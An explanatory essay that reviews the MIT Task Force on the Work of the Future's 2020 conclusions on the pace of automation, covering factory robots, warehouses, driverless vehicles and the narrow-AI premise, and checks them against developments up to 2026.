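# The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future on the pace of automation and AI

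## What the Task Force concluded, and the argument behind it

The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future was a group of faculty and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied, from 2018 to 2020, how robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies were entering American workplaces. They concluded that these technologies would have large effects on work, but that the effects would unfold over decades and would not include mass unemployment. They were much less optimistic about the quality of the jobs that would remain.

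L. Rafael Reif, then MIT's president, commissioned the Task Force in the spring of 2018. David Autor, a labor economist, and David Mindell, an engineer and historian of technology, chaired it. Elisabeth Reynolds, who directed MIT's Industrial Performance Center, a research group on firms and industries, was its executive director. More than 20 faculty members from 12 departments and over 20 graduate students took part. The faculty included roboticists, political scientists and an anthropologist. Executives, union leaders and former politicians sat on an advisory board.

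MIT News' *MIT launches task force on work of future* announced a two-year "empirical, interdisciplinary, and global study", though the resulting policy advice dealt with the United States. According to *The Work of the Future* (Autor, Mindell and Reynolds, 2020), Reif asked the task force to study the relationship between emerging technologies and work, help shape public discussion around "realistic expectations of technology", and look for ways to share the resulting prosperity. The wording implied that the expectations of 2018 were unrealistic.

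The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future published an interim report in September 2019. About 20 research briefs followed, on subjects including trucking, industrial robots, community colleges and the taxation of capital. Autor, Mindell and Reynolds drew the briefs together in the final report, published on November 17, 2020.

### The forecasts it answered

The Task Force began work amid widespread alarm about automation. Autor and colleagues recall a late-2017 New Yorker cover showing robots striding to work past a human beggar, and a "widely cited study" projecting that robots or AI could soon perform nearly half of all jobs in industrialized countries. They do not name the study, but the description fits the work of the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, whom the Task Force, in a note to its interim report, identifies as the most prominent of the forecasters.

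Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of employment in the United States was at high risk of computerization, perhaps within a decade or two. They and other machine-learning researchers first judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations, based on official descriptions of the abilities each one requires.

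The Task Force criticized forecasts of this kind on two grounds. The first was that they were of little use, because new technology will affect every job in some way and a count of affected jobs doesn't show what will happen to wages or careers. The second was that they left out individual firms' decisions about whether to buy the technology. *Manufacturing in America* (Berger, Sanneman et al., 2020), a research brief on factories, made this second criticism of Frey and Osborne, the consultancy McKinsey, the World Economic Forum, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson (himself a member of the Task Force) and Andrew McAfee. According to the brief, they all started from the technical properties of a new machine, extrapolated to its use on a large scale, and arrived at massive job losses.

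That criticism applies more to how the public used the 47 percent figure than to the paper itself. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were estimating what computers could potentially do, and that they did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate. But many readers took the number as a forecast, which was simple to check. Berger and colleagues reasoned that if robots were going to replace workers within five or ten years, researchers visiting factories between 2018 and 2020 should already have seen them arriving.

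The team interviewed owners and senior managers at 44 manufacturers in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona, more than half of which had taken part in an earlier MIT study. They asked every company the same questions, including what technologies it had bought over the past five years, what new skills the equipment needed, where it found people with those skills, and what happened to the person who used to work on the old machine. Other members of the Task Force studied an insurance company, healthcare systems, warehouses, German factories and the developers of driverless cars.

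A record of purchases is stronger evidence of how firms behave than a model of what a machine might do. But purchases made between 2013 and 2020 show how firms responded to the machines on sale in those years. They are a guide to later machines only if those are about as limited and as difficult to install.

### The conclusion on pace

Autor and colleagues listed six conclusions. The first is that technological change is replacing existing work and creating new work at the same time, without eliminating work altogether. The second reads, in full, "Momentous impacts of technological change are unfolding gradually." The other four concern pay, labor institutions, training and investment in innovation.

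The Task Force reported "substantial time lags, often on the scale of decades" between the birth of an invention and its effects on the workforce. In that time, someone has to turn the invention into a product, firms have to fit it into the way they work, and its use has to spread. The adoption lag is the time from invention to widespread use in ordinary firms, and Autor and colleagues put it at about four decades for many major technologies. The most profound labor market effects they found in their own research came less from AI or robots than from the internet, cloud computing and mobile phones, which were still spreading decades after their invention.

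The Task Force attributed the delay to the fact that plant managers and line operators, rather than the engineers and investors who imagine the future, decide whether to adopt new technology. They have to ship the day's goods, and they distrust new technology because most of it works badly at first. Adoption at scale therefore takes tens of thousands of small decisions by people responsible for output.

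Autor and colleagues meant the word "momentous" seriously. They thought that AI, robotics and 3D printing were poised to transform the economy. They disagreed with the alarming forecasts about when this would happen and whether it would leave people without work.

### Three premises

Machines that can do people's work cause mass unemployment only if firms install them, they take over whole jobs rather than parts of jobs, and the people they displace find no other work. The Task Force doubted each of these conditions. Nobody in the group set the reasoning out in quite this form, but the final report rests on three premises, one against each condition: firms adopt new machines slowly; the AI of the time was narrow, meaning that each system performed only the specific tasks it was built or trained to do; and economies create new work as machines take over the old. The group based the first premise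 on its factory visits and its forecast for driverless vehicles, the second on the judgment of its own computer scientists, and the third on US census records of occupations since 1940.

The premise about narrow AI depends on distinguishing a task, which is a single activity, from a job, which is the bundle of tasks that one worker performs. The Task Force uses the example of a radiologist in both of its reports. Software that interprets X-ray images takes over a key part of a radiologist's work, but only one of dozens of tasks. Autor and colleagues suggested that the radiologist could then spend more time examining patients and developing treatment plans. The Task Force also wrote in its interim report that it knew of no case in which machine learning had fully automated an occupation.

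The example is weak because a count of tasks doesn't show how many hours each one takes. If one task among dozens fills most of the working day, a hospital with good software for that task may need fewer radiologists, even though the occupation survives.

Whether it does so is the difference between augmentation and displacement. Augmentation means that a machine makes a worker more productive while the worker stays in the job. Displacement means that a machine takes over tasks that an employer used to pay people to do, whether the employer lays people off or leaves jobs unfilled. Imagine two hospitals, each with five radiologists and the same new software. One keeps all five and treats more patients; it has augmented them. The other waits until one of the five retires and does not hire a successor. It has displaced a radiologist without dismissing anybody. (Neither can do anything until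 it has the software working, and the adoption lag here runs from the first program that reads X-rays well to its routine use in an average hospital.)

The Task Force repeatedly found cases where automation reduced employment without layoffs. At the insurance company, AI software slowed hiring in the departments concerned but did not lead to the layoff of whole teams. At a large healthcare system, automation affected jobs mainly by eliminating open positions. Autor and colleagues acknowledged that layoffs and hiring slowdowns both end with fewer employees, but insisted that workers experience them very differently. That is true for existing employees, but a hiring slowdown harms the people who never get the job, and interviews inside the firm are a poor way to find them.

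The insurer also provided an example of augmentation. It bought more than a billion dollars' worth of legal services a year and employed a couple of dozen auditors to check the bills. Data scientists and programmers worked with the auditors, who at first resisted, to build a model that flagged suspicious charges. The model reached 85 percent accuracy, caught anomalies that the auditors had missed, and soon saved the firm millions of dollars a year, while the auditors moved on to more complex work. Building it took months of specialists' time and the chief executive's support, even though it handled only one well-defined task.

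The premises depend on one another. Autor and colleagues gave AI's difficulty with entirely novel situations as a key reason why companies still relied on people, so the narrowness of AI was part of their explanation for slow adoption. A more general AI would weaken both the premise that AI is narrow and the premise that adoption is slow. It would also cast doubt on the premise about new work, because a new occupation employs people only if they can do it better or more cheaply than a machine.

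### Capability, adoption and employment

Arguments about automation often confuse three questions: what AI can do, how fast firms adopt it, and what happens to total employment. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. The Task Force's interim report gives the example of bank tellers. Cash machines could do part of a teller's job, and banks installed them from the 1970s onward. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per branch fell by about a third. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose modestly. The tellers' work also changed. Someone who knew only what the machines could do, or only how many the banks had bought, would probably have predicted a fall in the number of tellers.

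Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate concerns what technology could do, while the Task Force's visits to firms provide evidence about what firms adopt. An advance in AI therefore does not by itself refute the Task Force's conclusion about pace, and slow adoption is not evidence that AI is weak. Neither source settles what happens to total employment, which depends on prices, demand, and what displaced workers do next. Even if total employment stays stable, some workers may have lost out.

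### Why gradual did not mean harmless

"The sky is not falling, but it is slowly lowering," Autor told MIT News in *Report outlines route toward better jobs, wider prosperity*. The Task Force was worried because most U.S. workers had gained little from the previous four decades of gradual technological change. Autor and colleagues report that output per hour rose by 66 percent between 1978 and 2016, while the median worker's pay rose by 9 percent. After inflation, men without a four-year college degree earned 10 to 20 percent less per week in 2017 than in 1980.

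Technology contributed to this. Computers made highly educated people more productive and took over routine work in offices and factories, where many people without degrees had earned a decent living. Middle-skill occupations provided 38 percent of American employment in 1970 and 23 percent in 2016, a fall that the Task Force's interim report attributes partly to trade. Many workers who might once have held such jobs ended up in low-paid work in cleaning, food service or security. Some of the machines also added little to growth. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call these "so-so technologies". A self-checkout kiosk, for example, displaces a cashier mostly by handing the cashier's task to the customer.

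Medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictated notes, show how the slow decline of an occupation can hurt its workers. Their employment and wages had been falling relative to other workers' since the early 2000s. Hospital managers found them hard to place elsewhere and let many of them go after adopting electronic health records.

The Task Force put much of the blame on American institutions. Other rich countries had the same computers and faced the same global competition. Between 1995 and 2013, median pay in the United States grew 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than productivity. Of the 24 countries compared, only Poland and Korea had a larger gap; Canada's was 0.7 points and Germany's 0.2. Autor and colleagues conceded that a gap in so many countries suggests technology is one cause. Comparing countries cannot cleanly separate the causes, but differences this large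 are hard to explain by technology that all of them could buy. The Task Force singled out American weaknesses such as weak unions, labor laws written for an earlier economy, an opening to trade with little help for the workers it hurt, and a federal minimum wage worth about 35 percent less in 2020 than in 1979.

If AI and robots arrived under those institutions, Autor and colleagues expected more of the same: pressure on wages and benefits, and a labor market split further between well-paid professionals and insecure service workers. This could happen even if the machines arrived slowly. The long adoption lag was valuable because it left time to change the institutions first, and to let some of the adjustment happen through retirement and training. In the same report, they wrote that the country had "no time to spare" in preparing. Both claims can be true, because laws and training systems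 also take years to change. But the case for reform then depends on the length of the lag, since a shorter one would leave less time to act and make the need for action greater.

The Task Force proposed more federal money for training, much of it through community colleges. It also proposed a minimum wage of at least 40 percent of the national median, broader unemployment insurance, and stronger collective bargaining rights. It wanted more public spending on research, and a tax code that no longer favored buying machines over employing and training people.

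## Slow adoption: factories, warehouses and driverless vehicles

The Task Force's premise that firms adopt new machines slowly was based on research into factories, warehouses and road vehicles. The most direct evidence came from the factory study, led by the political scientist Suzanne Berger.

Berger and colleagues visited 44 American manufacturers, 34 of which had fewer than 500 employees. Firms of that size make up more than 98 percent of American manufacturing establishments and employ 43 percent of manufacturing workers. One of the 34, an auto supplier in Ohio, had 105 robots. Japanese companies had bought it after MIT researchers first visited in 2010, and its Ohio workforce had since grown from 120 to 260. The other small and medium-sized manufacturers they visited in Ohio had bought a total of one robot in five years, a welding arm for a naval contract. Those in Arizona had bought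 three, and those in Massachusetts had bought one. Robots were scarce in the larger firms too, although the team visited no car assembly plants, which have used them since the 1980s.

Almost all of these firms had recently bought other equipment or software, such as laser cutters, 3D printers and computer-controlled machine tools. The team did not count the machine tools as robots, because they are less flexible and cannot switch to a task such as picking up parts. The distinction is reasonable, but it means a count of robots understates automation. At a small Arizona metalworking shop, each manual lathe had needed its own operator, while one person could look after three to five of the new computer-controlled lathes.

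Firms also tended to keep their old machines when they bought new ones. One owner still used milling machines that his father had bought in the 1940s, and still had work for the machinists who knew how to run them. The machines took about 20 hours to set up for each job, but then made more parts, and made them more precisely, than his new equipment.

### Why a small order cannot pay for a robot

Small manufacturers typically make many different parts, in small batches, for customers in several industries. The robots on sale when Berger and colleagues made their visits were hard to adapt to this work. A new part could require new programming, a different gripper and a new arrangement of conveyors. One Arizona company told the researchers that "hubris" was the reason it had taken almost seven years to work out which single operation its robot could do well.

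Several owners wanted a robot but had never won an order large enough to justify one. A supplier to Tesla said he would have bought a robot if he had known four years earlier how much Tesla would order, but Tesla made no long-term commitments.

Managers told Berger and colleagues that a robot's purchase price was only about a quarter of the total cost of installing it, and the director of MassRobotics, an industry group, confirmed the figure. The rest went on programming the robot and fitting it into the production line, with conveyors, cameras, controls and safety fencing. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) reports similar findings from nine interviews in Germany, France and Italy. One robot maker put integration at four to five times the cost of the robot, and a manufacturer thought automation worthwhile only for large production runs. When a production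 line closed, some manufacturers found it cheaper to throw the robots away than to adapt them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot costs $50,000, installing it costs another $150,000, and it saves $3 of labor on every part. The firm would have to make about 66,700 parts to recover its $200,000. An order for 10,000 parts would save $30,000, leaving the firm $170,000 short. Halving the price of the robot would only lower the break-even point to about 58,300 parts.

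More orders do not solve the problem if each customer wants something different. If adapting the installation to a new part costs $75,000 and the robot saves only $30,000 on the order, the firm loses $45,000 each time. A car plant that makes the same part half a million times does not have this problem.

If setting the robot up for each new part, including the first, cost only $10,000, the same small orders would pay for the robot by the third one. The adoption lag in small factories therefore depends heavily on how much skilled labor it takes to give a robot a new task. Better software could reduce that cost even if the robots stayed the same.

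### How far the factory evidence reaches

The firms were not a random sample. According to the appendix on selection, an earlier MIT project had bought a list of manufacturers that doubled their sales between 2004 and 2008 while adding workers, and kept those with more than 20 employees and more than $5 million in revenue. Researchers interviewed 53 of them between 2010 and 2013. In 2018, Berger and colleagues asked to revisit the firms in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona. They interviewed 27 again and added 18 nearby firms in the same industries, for a total of 45. This does not match the main text, which gives 34 small and medium-sized manufacturers. The researchers found the large companies through MIT contacts and referrals.

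For the question of pace, this selection probably makes the finding stronger. Firms that had once grown so quickly were likelier than the average small manufacturer to have the money and the ambition to buy robots, and they still bought few. (Their growth spurt was, admittedly, a decade old by the time of the visits.)

Of 21 firms that the team first studied in 2012 and revisited before the pandemic, all but two said they had added workers. This evidence on jobs is weaker because the team could not revisit any firm that had closed, perhaps after losing its customers to a more automated competitor. Berger and colleagues cite surveys from Europe and Canada in which employment rose at some firms that adopted robots early and fell at competitors that did not. A study of surviving firms would pick up the gains but miss many of the losses.

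The researchers also relied on managers' accounts of what had happened to their workers. Managers have reasons to play down layoffs, but some were frank. A large plant near Boston employed half as many people as it had 20 years earlier, and several managers at large companies said they were aiming for a factory with hardly any workers. The German managers said they had already cut every factory job they could and expected automation to reduce office jobs next.

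The visits are good evidence that in 2020 small American manufacturers were not about to replace their workers with robots, but much weaker evidence that automation had not harmed workers.

### Robot installations since 2020

Robot installations have risen unevenly since 2020, without the sudden surge that the alarming forecasts implied. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, American firms installed almost 38,500 industrial robots in 2025. That was 12 percent more than the year before, but fewer than in two earlier years. Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000, and the number in operation reached 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier.

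More than half of the new robots went to China, which installed 354,000, about nine times as many as the United States. China has many more factory workers, so the gap per worker is smaller, but a difference this large suggests that robots don't spread at a single natural speed. The speed depends on what factories make, in what quantities, and how much governments and owners want to invest. Germany, where Shah's team did much of its research, installed fewer than 25,000, 8 percent fewer than in 2024.

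The federation, which represents the robot industry, expects annual installations to reach 806,000 by 2029. It credits easier programming and integration with lowering costs and attracting new kinds of customers. Programming and integration costs kept robots out of the small factories in Ohio. But national totals combine small suppliers with large car plants, so they cannot show whether a firm with an order for 10,000 parts would now buy a robot.

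### Warehouses

Warehouses were automating slowly while hiring very fast. In *Warehousing, Trucking, and Technology*, Mehta and Levy (2020) found that online shopping had so far created far more jobs than automation had removed. Mehta said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that warehouse employment had risen from 440,000 in 2000 to 1.3 million in 2019. The Task Force's final report gives 1.1 million, but employment had more than doubled by either figure.

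Because of online shopping, warehouses that used to send goods to shops in bulk now had to find and pack single items for individual customers, and people were much better at this than machines. Robotic arms could not yet reliably recognize and grasp a stream of different objects, and no robot on the market could even take the plastic wrapping off a pallet. The Task Force cites a 2019 industry survey in which 80 percent of respondents used warehouse management software and 63 percent used conveyors and sorting systems, but only 22 percent had automated storage and retrieval and 15 percent had autonomous mobile robots. Warehouse productivity had fallen since 2014, and by 2019 it was lower than in 2000.

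The Task Force estimated that technology that could endanger the many jobs in picking and packing was three to five years away, or between 2023 and 2025. The technology would then take longer to spread, because refitting an old warehouse is expensive and disruptive. Mehta and Levy expected automation to start reducing the total number of jobs in eight to ten years, or roughly 2028 to 2030.

The first estimate looks about right. Supply Chain Digest's *Here come the Robotic Picking Arms in Distribution* (January 2022) described picking robots that were already in use in some warehouses but still years from being widespread. In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that the company said could pick and stow about three quarters of the kinds of items in its warehouses.

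Amazon is not a typical warehouse operator, however. The Task Force had predicted that the largest firms would automate first because they could afford the expense and bear the risk, and a robot that works at Amazon may be of little use to a regional warehouse with a tenth of the volume. The forecast about total employment cannot be checked until 2028 at the earliest.

### The forecast for driverless vehicles

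Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy*, made the Task Force's most specific predictions. They focused mainly on Level 4 automation, in which a vehicle drives without human supervision but only within a restricted area. They expected widespread use of vehicles with no safety driver on board to take "at least a decade", and longer in rural areas and places with hard winters. They predicted that driverless taxis would become more common by 2025 and spread gradually through cities. Even in trucking, one of the easier cases, they expected "only limited use by 2030", and they thought other vehicles were unlikely to be adopted any faster.

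They mainly argued that success in one place does not transfer easily to another. The driverless cars of 2020 relied on maps accurate to a few centimeters, which were expensive to make and had to be kept up to date. Snow, an awkward junction or a police officer directing traffic could cause a system to fail even if it worked well on a wide, dry street in Arizona. The cars also needed people to monitor them remotely, and nobody knew how many cars one person could supervise. Despite these expenses, the cars had to compete on price with human drivers, who were also getting better safety technology.

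Driverless vehicles could affect many jobs. In 2018 the United States had about 370,000 taxi drivers, ride-hailing drivers and chauffeurs, and almost 2 million drivers of heavy trucks. Leonard and colleagues cite an estimate by the sociologist Steve Viscelli that automation would put about 294,000 truck-driving jobs at risk over 25 years.

Berger and colleagues, also members of the Task Force, were more dismissive. They wrote that fully autonomous vehicles would arrive "many years from now, if ever", and that for the foreseeable future new technology would assist drivers rather than replace them.

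### Robotaxis in 2026

That last prediction was wrong. In early 2020 Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave between 1,000 and 2,000 rides a week in Arizona. Only 5 to 10 percent of them, or at most about 200 a week, had no backup driver in the car. In September 2026 Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, according to official data that Hubbard (2026) analyzes in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

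Waymo now operates well beyond California and Arizona. Its service reached 14 cities when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In October it dropped the waiting list in three of its newer markets, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

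Leonard and colleagues were more accurate than Berger's team. They expected driverless taxis to multiply and spread through cities, and they did. Their claim that wide coverage would take at least a decade is about area, not the number of rides. That decade ends in 2030, and the claim has held so far. Waymo serves parts of 14 metropolitan areas, and Denver is the only one with long, snowy winters.

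The fleet is also small compared with the occupation it might displace. Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger (2026) repeats in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, total more than 3,600 cars. A robotaxi can work longer hours than a driver, so one car may do the work of more than one person, but a few thousand cars cannot have displaced more than a small share of 370,000 drivers.

Some of the difficulties that Leonard and colleagues described have persisted. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and ridership in California dipped before recovering in September. In the third quarter, its cars in the state stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, or about four times for every 100 rides. Stops increased in proportion to miles driven, so the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. The figures do not show how many people Waymo employs to handle these stops.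 The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

It is also unclear whether the business is profitable. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. The division includes other ventures, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. Unlike most transport companies, Alphabet can afford losses of this size for years.

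### Driverless trucks

Leonard and colleagues expected driverless taxis to be adopted no faster than driverless trucks, but taxis are well ahead.

The task force was right to doubt the truck companies' promises. TuSimple, a developer of driverless trucks, had planned to run them between Los Angeles and Jacksonville by 2023 and nationwide by 2024, but in December 2023 it announced it was winding down its American operations. Another developer, Aurora, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without anyone in the driver's seat in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it had put an observer there at the request of the truck's manufacturer.

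A service on one route counts as "limited use", so the forecast for trucks can now be wrong only if driverless trucks become common before 2030. That is unlikely because heavy trucks stay on American roads for an average of 14 years, according to the Task Force, so owners replace only about one in 14 each year.

A hypothetical fleet has 1,400 trucks with evenly spread ages, and its owner replaces the oldest 100 every year. If every truck bought from January 2027 onward were driverless, 400 trucks, or 29 percent of the fleet, would be driverless by the end of 2030. The fleet would not reach half until the end of 2033. A gradual shift is more realistic. If the driverless share of new trucks rose steadily from zero to 100 percent over ten years, about 36 percent of the fleet would be driverless at the end of that period.

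The arithmetic is based on owners keeping their old trucks until they wear out. The Task Force acknowledged that owners might retire them sooner if something sufficiently better became available, and a truck that needs no driver or rest breaks could well be that much better. Newer trucks also tend to cover more miles than old ones, so driverless trucks would carry a larger share of the freight than their share of the fleet. And a new company does not have to wait for existing trucks to wear out. Waymo built its service by adding its own cars to the streets, and a freight company with enough money could do the same, leaving competitors without loads for trucks that could still run for years.

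## The judgment that AI was narrow, and what happened next

The Task Force's premise that AI was narrow came from its computer scientists. Malone, Rus and Laubacher (2020) explained it most fully in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, a research brief published the month after the final report. Thomas Malone and Robert Laubacher led MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence. Daniela Rus, a member of the Task Force, directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory.

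The Task Force defined narrow AI as AI that can tackle only a limited number of problems within a narrow scope. Google's AlphaGo had beaten the world's top-ranked player at the board game Go, but it could do nothing else. IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but IBM needed a substantially different version to help doctors. People have general intelligence, which lets them do many kinds of task in many different settings. A machine with that ability would be artificial general intelligence (AGI).

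Malone and colleagues also used AGI to mean "human-level" AI, which is a higher standard, because a system could do a wide variety of tasks and still do many of them worse than a person. They had no name for that kind of system, which was the kind developed next.

Most of the limits they listed were limits of deep learning, in which a program adjusts millions of numerical weights until its outputs match a set of examples. People usually had to label the examples by hand. The systems were brittle. One classified a photograph of a dog as an ostrich after the image was changed too slightly for a person to notice. They were also poor at reasoning. A program that labeled a picture as a beach compared pixels without understanding what a beach is. The systems also needed a lot of computing power and could not explain their answers.

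People would therefore keep the advantage in work that needed social skill, common sense or physical skill in unpredictable places. The examples were comforting a cancer patient, realizing that a caller from out of town is unlikely to want a local restaurant table in five minutes, and repairing the plumbing under a kitchen sink.

### Narrow AI in two large organizations

The Task Force's studies of an insurer and a hospital system show these limits in practice. *Digital Transformation in a White Collar Firm* (Reynolds, Brown and Ryan, 2021) draws on about 25 interviews at the insurer between spring 2019 and summer 2020. The firm had tried robotic process automation, software that follows fixed rules to do routine computer work. It replaced more than 60 workers in 2018, but that was far less than consultants had promised. One manager said the firm had expected to automate steps one to nine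 of a process but had managed only two to four. People with the same job turned out to do it in different ways. Automation also made the firm's systems harder to improve, because the slightest change to an old claims system could break the automation.

The model for auditing legal bills did much better, though it took months to build. Much of the difficulty was with language. The pilot version only had to decide whether photocopying was an allowed expense, but the rules differed between states, and the 12,000 claims staff typed "duplicating", "photocopying" or "Xeroxing". Between 40 and 50 percent of the auditors initially said the model would never work.

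The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future wrote at the start of its technology chapter that this system required the firm to hire more auditors. Its detailed account a few pages later does not support this claim, and reports slower hiring in the departments concerned. Reynolds and colleagues do report that the legal department had grown since 2006, but that period began long before the model existed.

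Managers at the hospital system used process automation to scan medical records, check clinicians' licenses and send out drug recall notices. One executive thought it could take over 50 to 60 percent of human resources work, but said that 13 departments had 13 different ways of doing things. A senior leader told the researchers that "no worker has been fully replaced by automation", and most people whose tasks disappeared found other work in a growing organization. But electronic health records put many medical transcriptionists out of work, so the leader's statement is true only if those records do not count as automation.

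In both organizations, the main effect on employment was fewer hires, and the effect wasn't larger because people did the work in many different ways. Software that follows fixed rules, or that learns one task from labeled examples, handles such variety badly. The finding about hiring is therefore a poor guide to what employers would do with software that could handle that variety.

### How the brief treated GPT-3

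An early version of such software already existed. In the summer of 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model trained on roughly 500 billion words. Malone and colleagues called it a step toward AGI because it could perform a wide range of tasks that nobody had explicitly trained it to do.

GPT-3 did not fit their definition of narrow AI. The first limit on their list did not apply to it either, because it learned by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which nobody had to label. They noted that learning without labels had worked well for language, but presented it as one of several research directions. They concluded that GPT-3 wrote remarkably human-like text without really understanding it, and that predictions of imminent AGI should still be treated with caution. Soon afterwards Malone told MIT News that AI programs had "only specialized intelligence".

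Caution was reasonable, because GPT-3 made many elementary mistakes. But Malone and colleagues underestimated how much the same method might improve with more data and computing power. They reported that the computing power needed to train the largest models was doubling every three and a half months, but discussed this only as a cost. It was also a sign of how much developers were willing to spend to improve the models.

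### The argument that AGI is always 20 years away

Malone and colleagues thought human-level AI was "probably still many decades in the future". They argued mainly from a review of past predictions, which found that both experts and non-experts had, on average, expected it in about 20 years. Human-level AI had therefore seemed about 20 years away for 60 years, and they thought the prediction very unlikely to be right this time.

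The review does not support such a simple summary. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Of the 62 they attributed to experts, 21 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future. Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded how each person had reached a prediction, and some people appeared in both groups. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54 percent of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers. The data were sparse, but they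 suggest that expecting AGI in about 20 years was most common among people who had chosen to work on it. Malone and colleagues repeated the error four years after Grace published the correction.

Even if every past forecast of AGI had failed, that would not show that AGI is many decades away. Suppose it arrives in 2040. A forecaster who said "20 years" in 1960, and again every ten years, would have been wrong six times by 2010 and right in 2020. The failures would be a good reason to ignore the forecaster, but they would not justify a forecast of 50 years instead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded, more modestly, that everyone should be much less certain about the date. Their doubts about expert intuition apply equally to the forecast of "many decades", for which Malone and colleagues offered no model. Malone and colleagues were more careful about individual tasks, and wrote that they knew of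 no accurate statement of the form "computers will never" do something.

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, to illustrate how hard it is to predict when an insight will come. They guessed from its age that a solution was probably not close.

### The limits since 2020

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had discovered with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it using several proof-checkers.

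Weak reasoning is therefore no longer a general limit on AI. Whether the models understand mathematics as people do matters little to anyone who only needs a correct proof. But mathematics has an unusual advantage because a computer can easily reject a bad step. Few office tasks can be checked this way. An insurer may still need an auditor to determine whether a model has judged a legal bill correctly.

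Firms that use AI rather than build it mostly no longer need large labeled datasets. General-purpose models learn mainly from unlabeled material, as GPT-3 did, although developers still pay people to rate and correct their answers. A current model can recognize, without help from the insurer's data scientists, that "Xeroxing" means photocopying. It would still need the insurer's rules and access to its bills, but a large part of the work that took months in the Task Force's example is now done before the insurer starts using the model.

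Agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, can also complete much longer tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of the coding tasks they can finish by how long a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated in April that this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI would go from completing one-hour tasks to completing six-to-eight-hour tasks in a year. However, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, warn that nobody knows what task length would allow a company to do without its programmers, or whether any length would.

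Long tasks give a system many chances to go wrong, so this progress is also some evidence that AI has become less brittle. It still fails in unfamiliar situations, and Waymo's driverless cars still need remote assistance.

Common sense is harder to measure, but a current chatbot can easily handle the example of the out-of-town caller. Machines have also taken over some work that depends on social skill. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, found that some customer service representatives now oversee a bot's conversation with a customer instead of talking to the customer themselves. Comforting a cancer patient may be different, because if the patient values another person's company, a more capable model will not necessarily be a better substitute.

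Dexterity has probably changed least. Amazon's Vulcan robot can handle most kinds of items in the company's warehouses, but a warehouse is far more orderly than the space under a sink. Driverless cars cope with unpredictable surroundings, but they have to avoid touching things, while a plumber has to grip, twist and pull them. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who advised the Task Force, proposed the work of a home health aide as a test for AGI. An aide physically supports a frail person, watches for changes in behavior, and talks to the family and doctors. No evidence from warehouses or roads suggests that a machine could do that whole job in 2026.

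The premise that AI was narrow no longer holds for much of the work people do on computers, though the limits on physical work have held up better. This weakens the Task Force's forecast that AI would spread gradually through offices, which was based partly on limits the technology has since overcome.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Some forecasters now expect AI to match people at nearly all office work within a few years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, gives the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a research group. The forecasters all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance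 that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their main reason was a new estimate by METR, which judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4 percent.

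That relies heavily on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If the true figure were 1.3, and AI still accounted for 80 percent of the speed-up, AI would be speeding up progress by less than a quarter.

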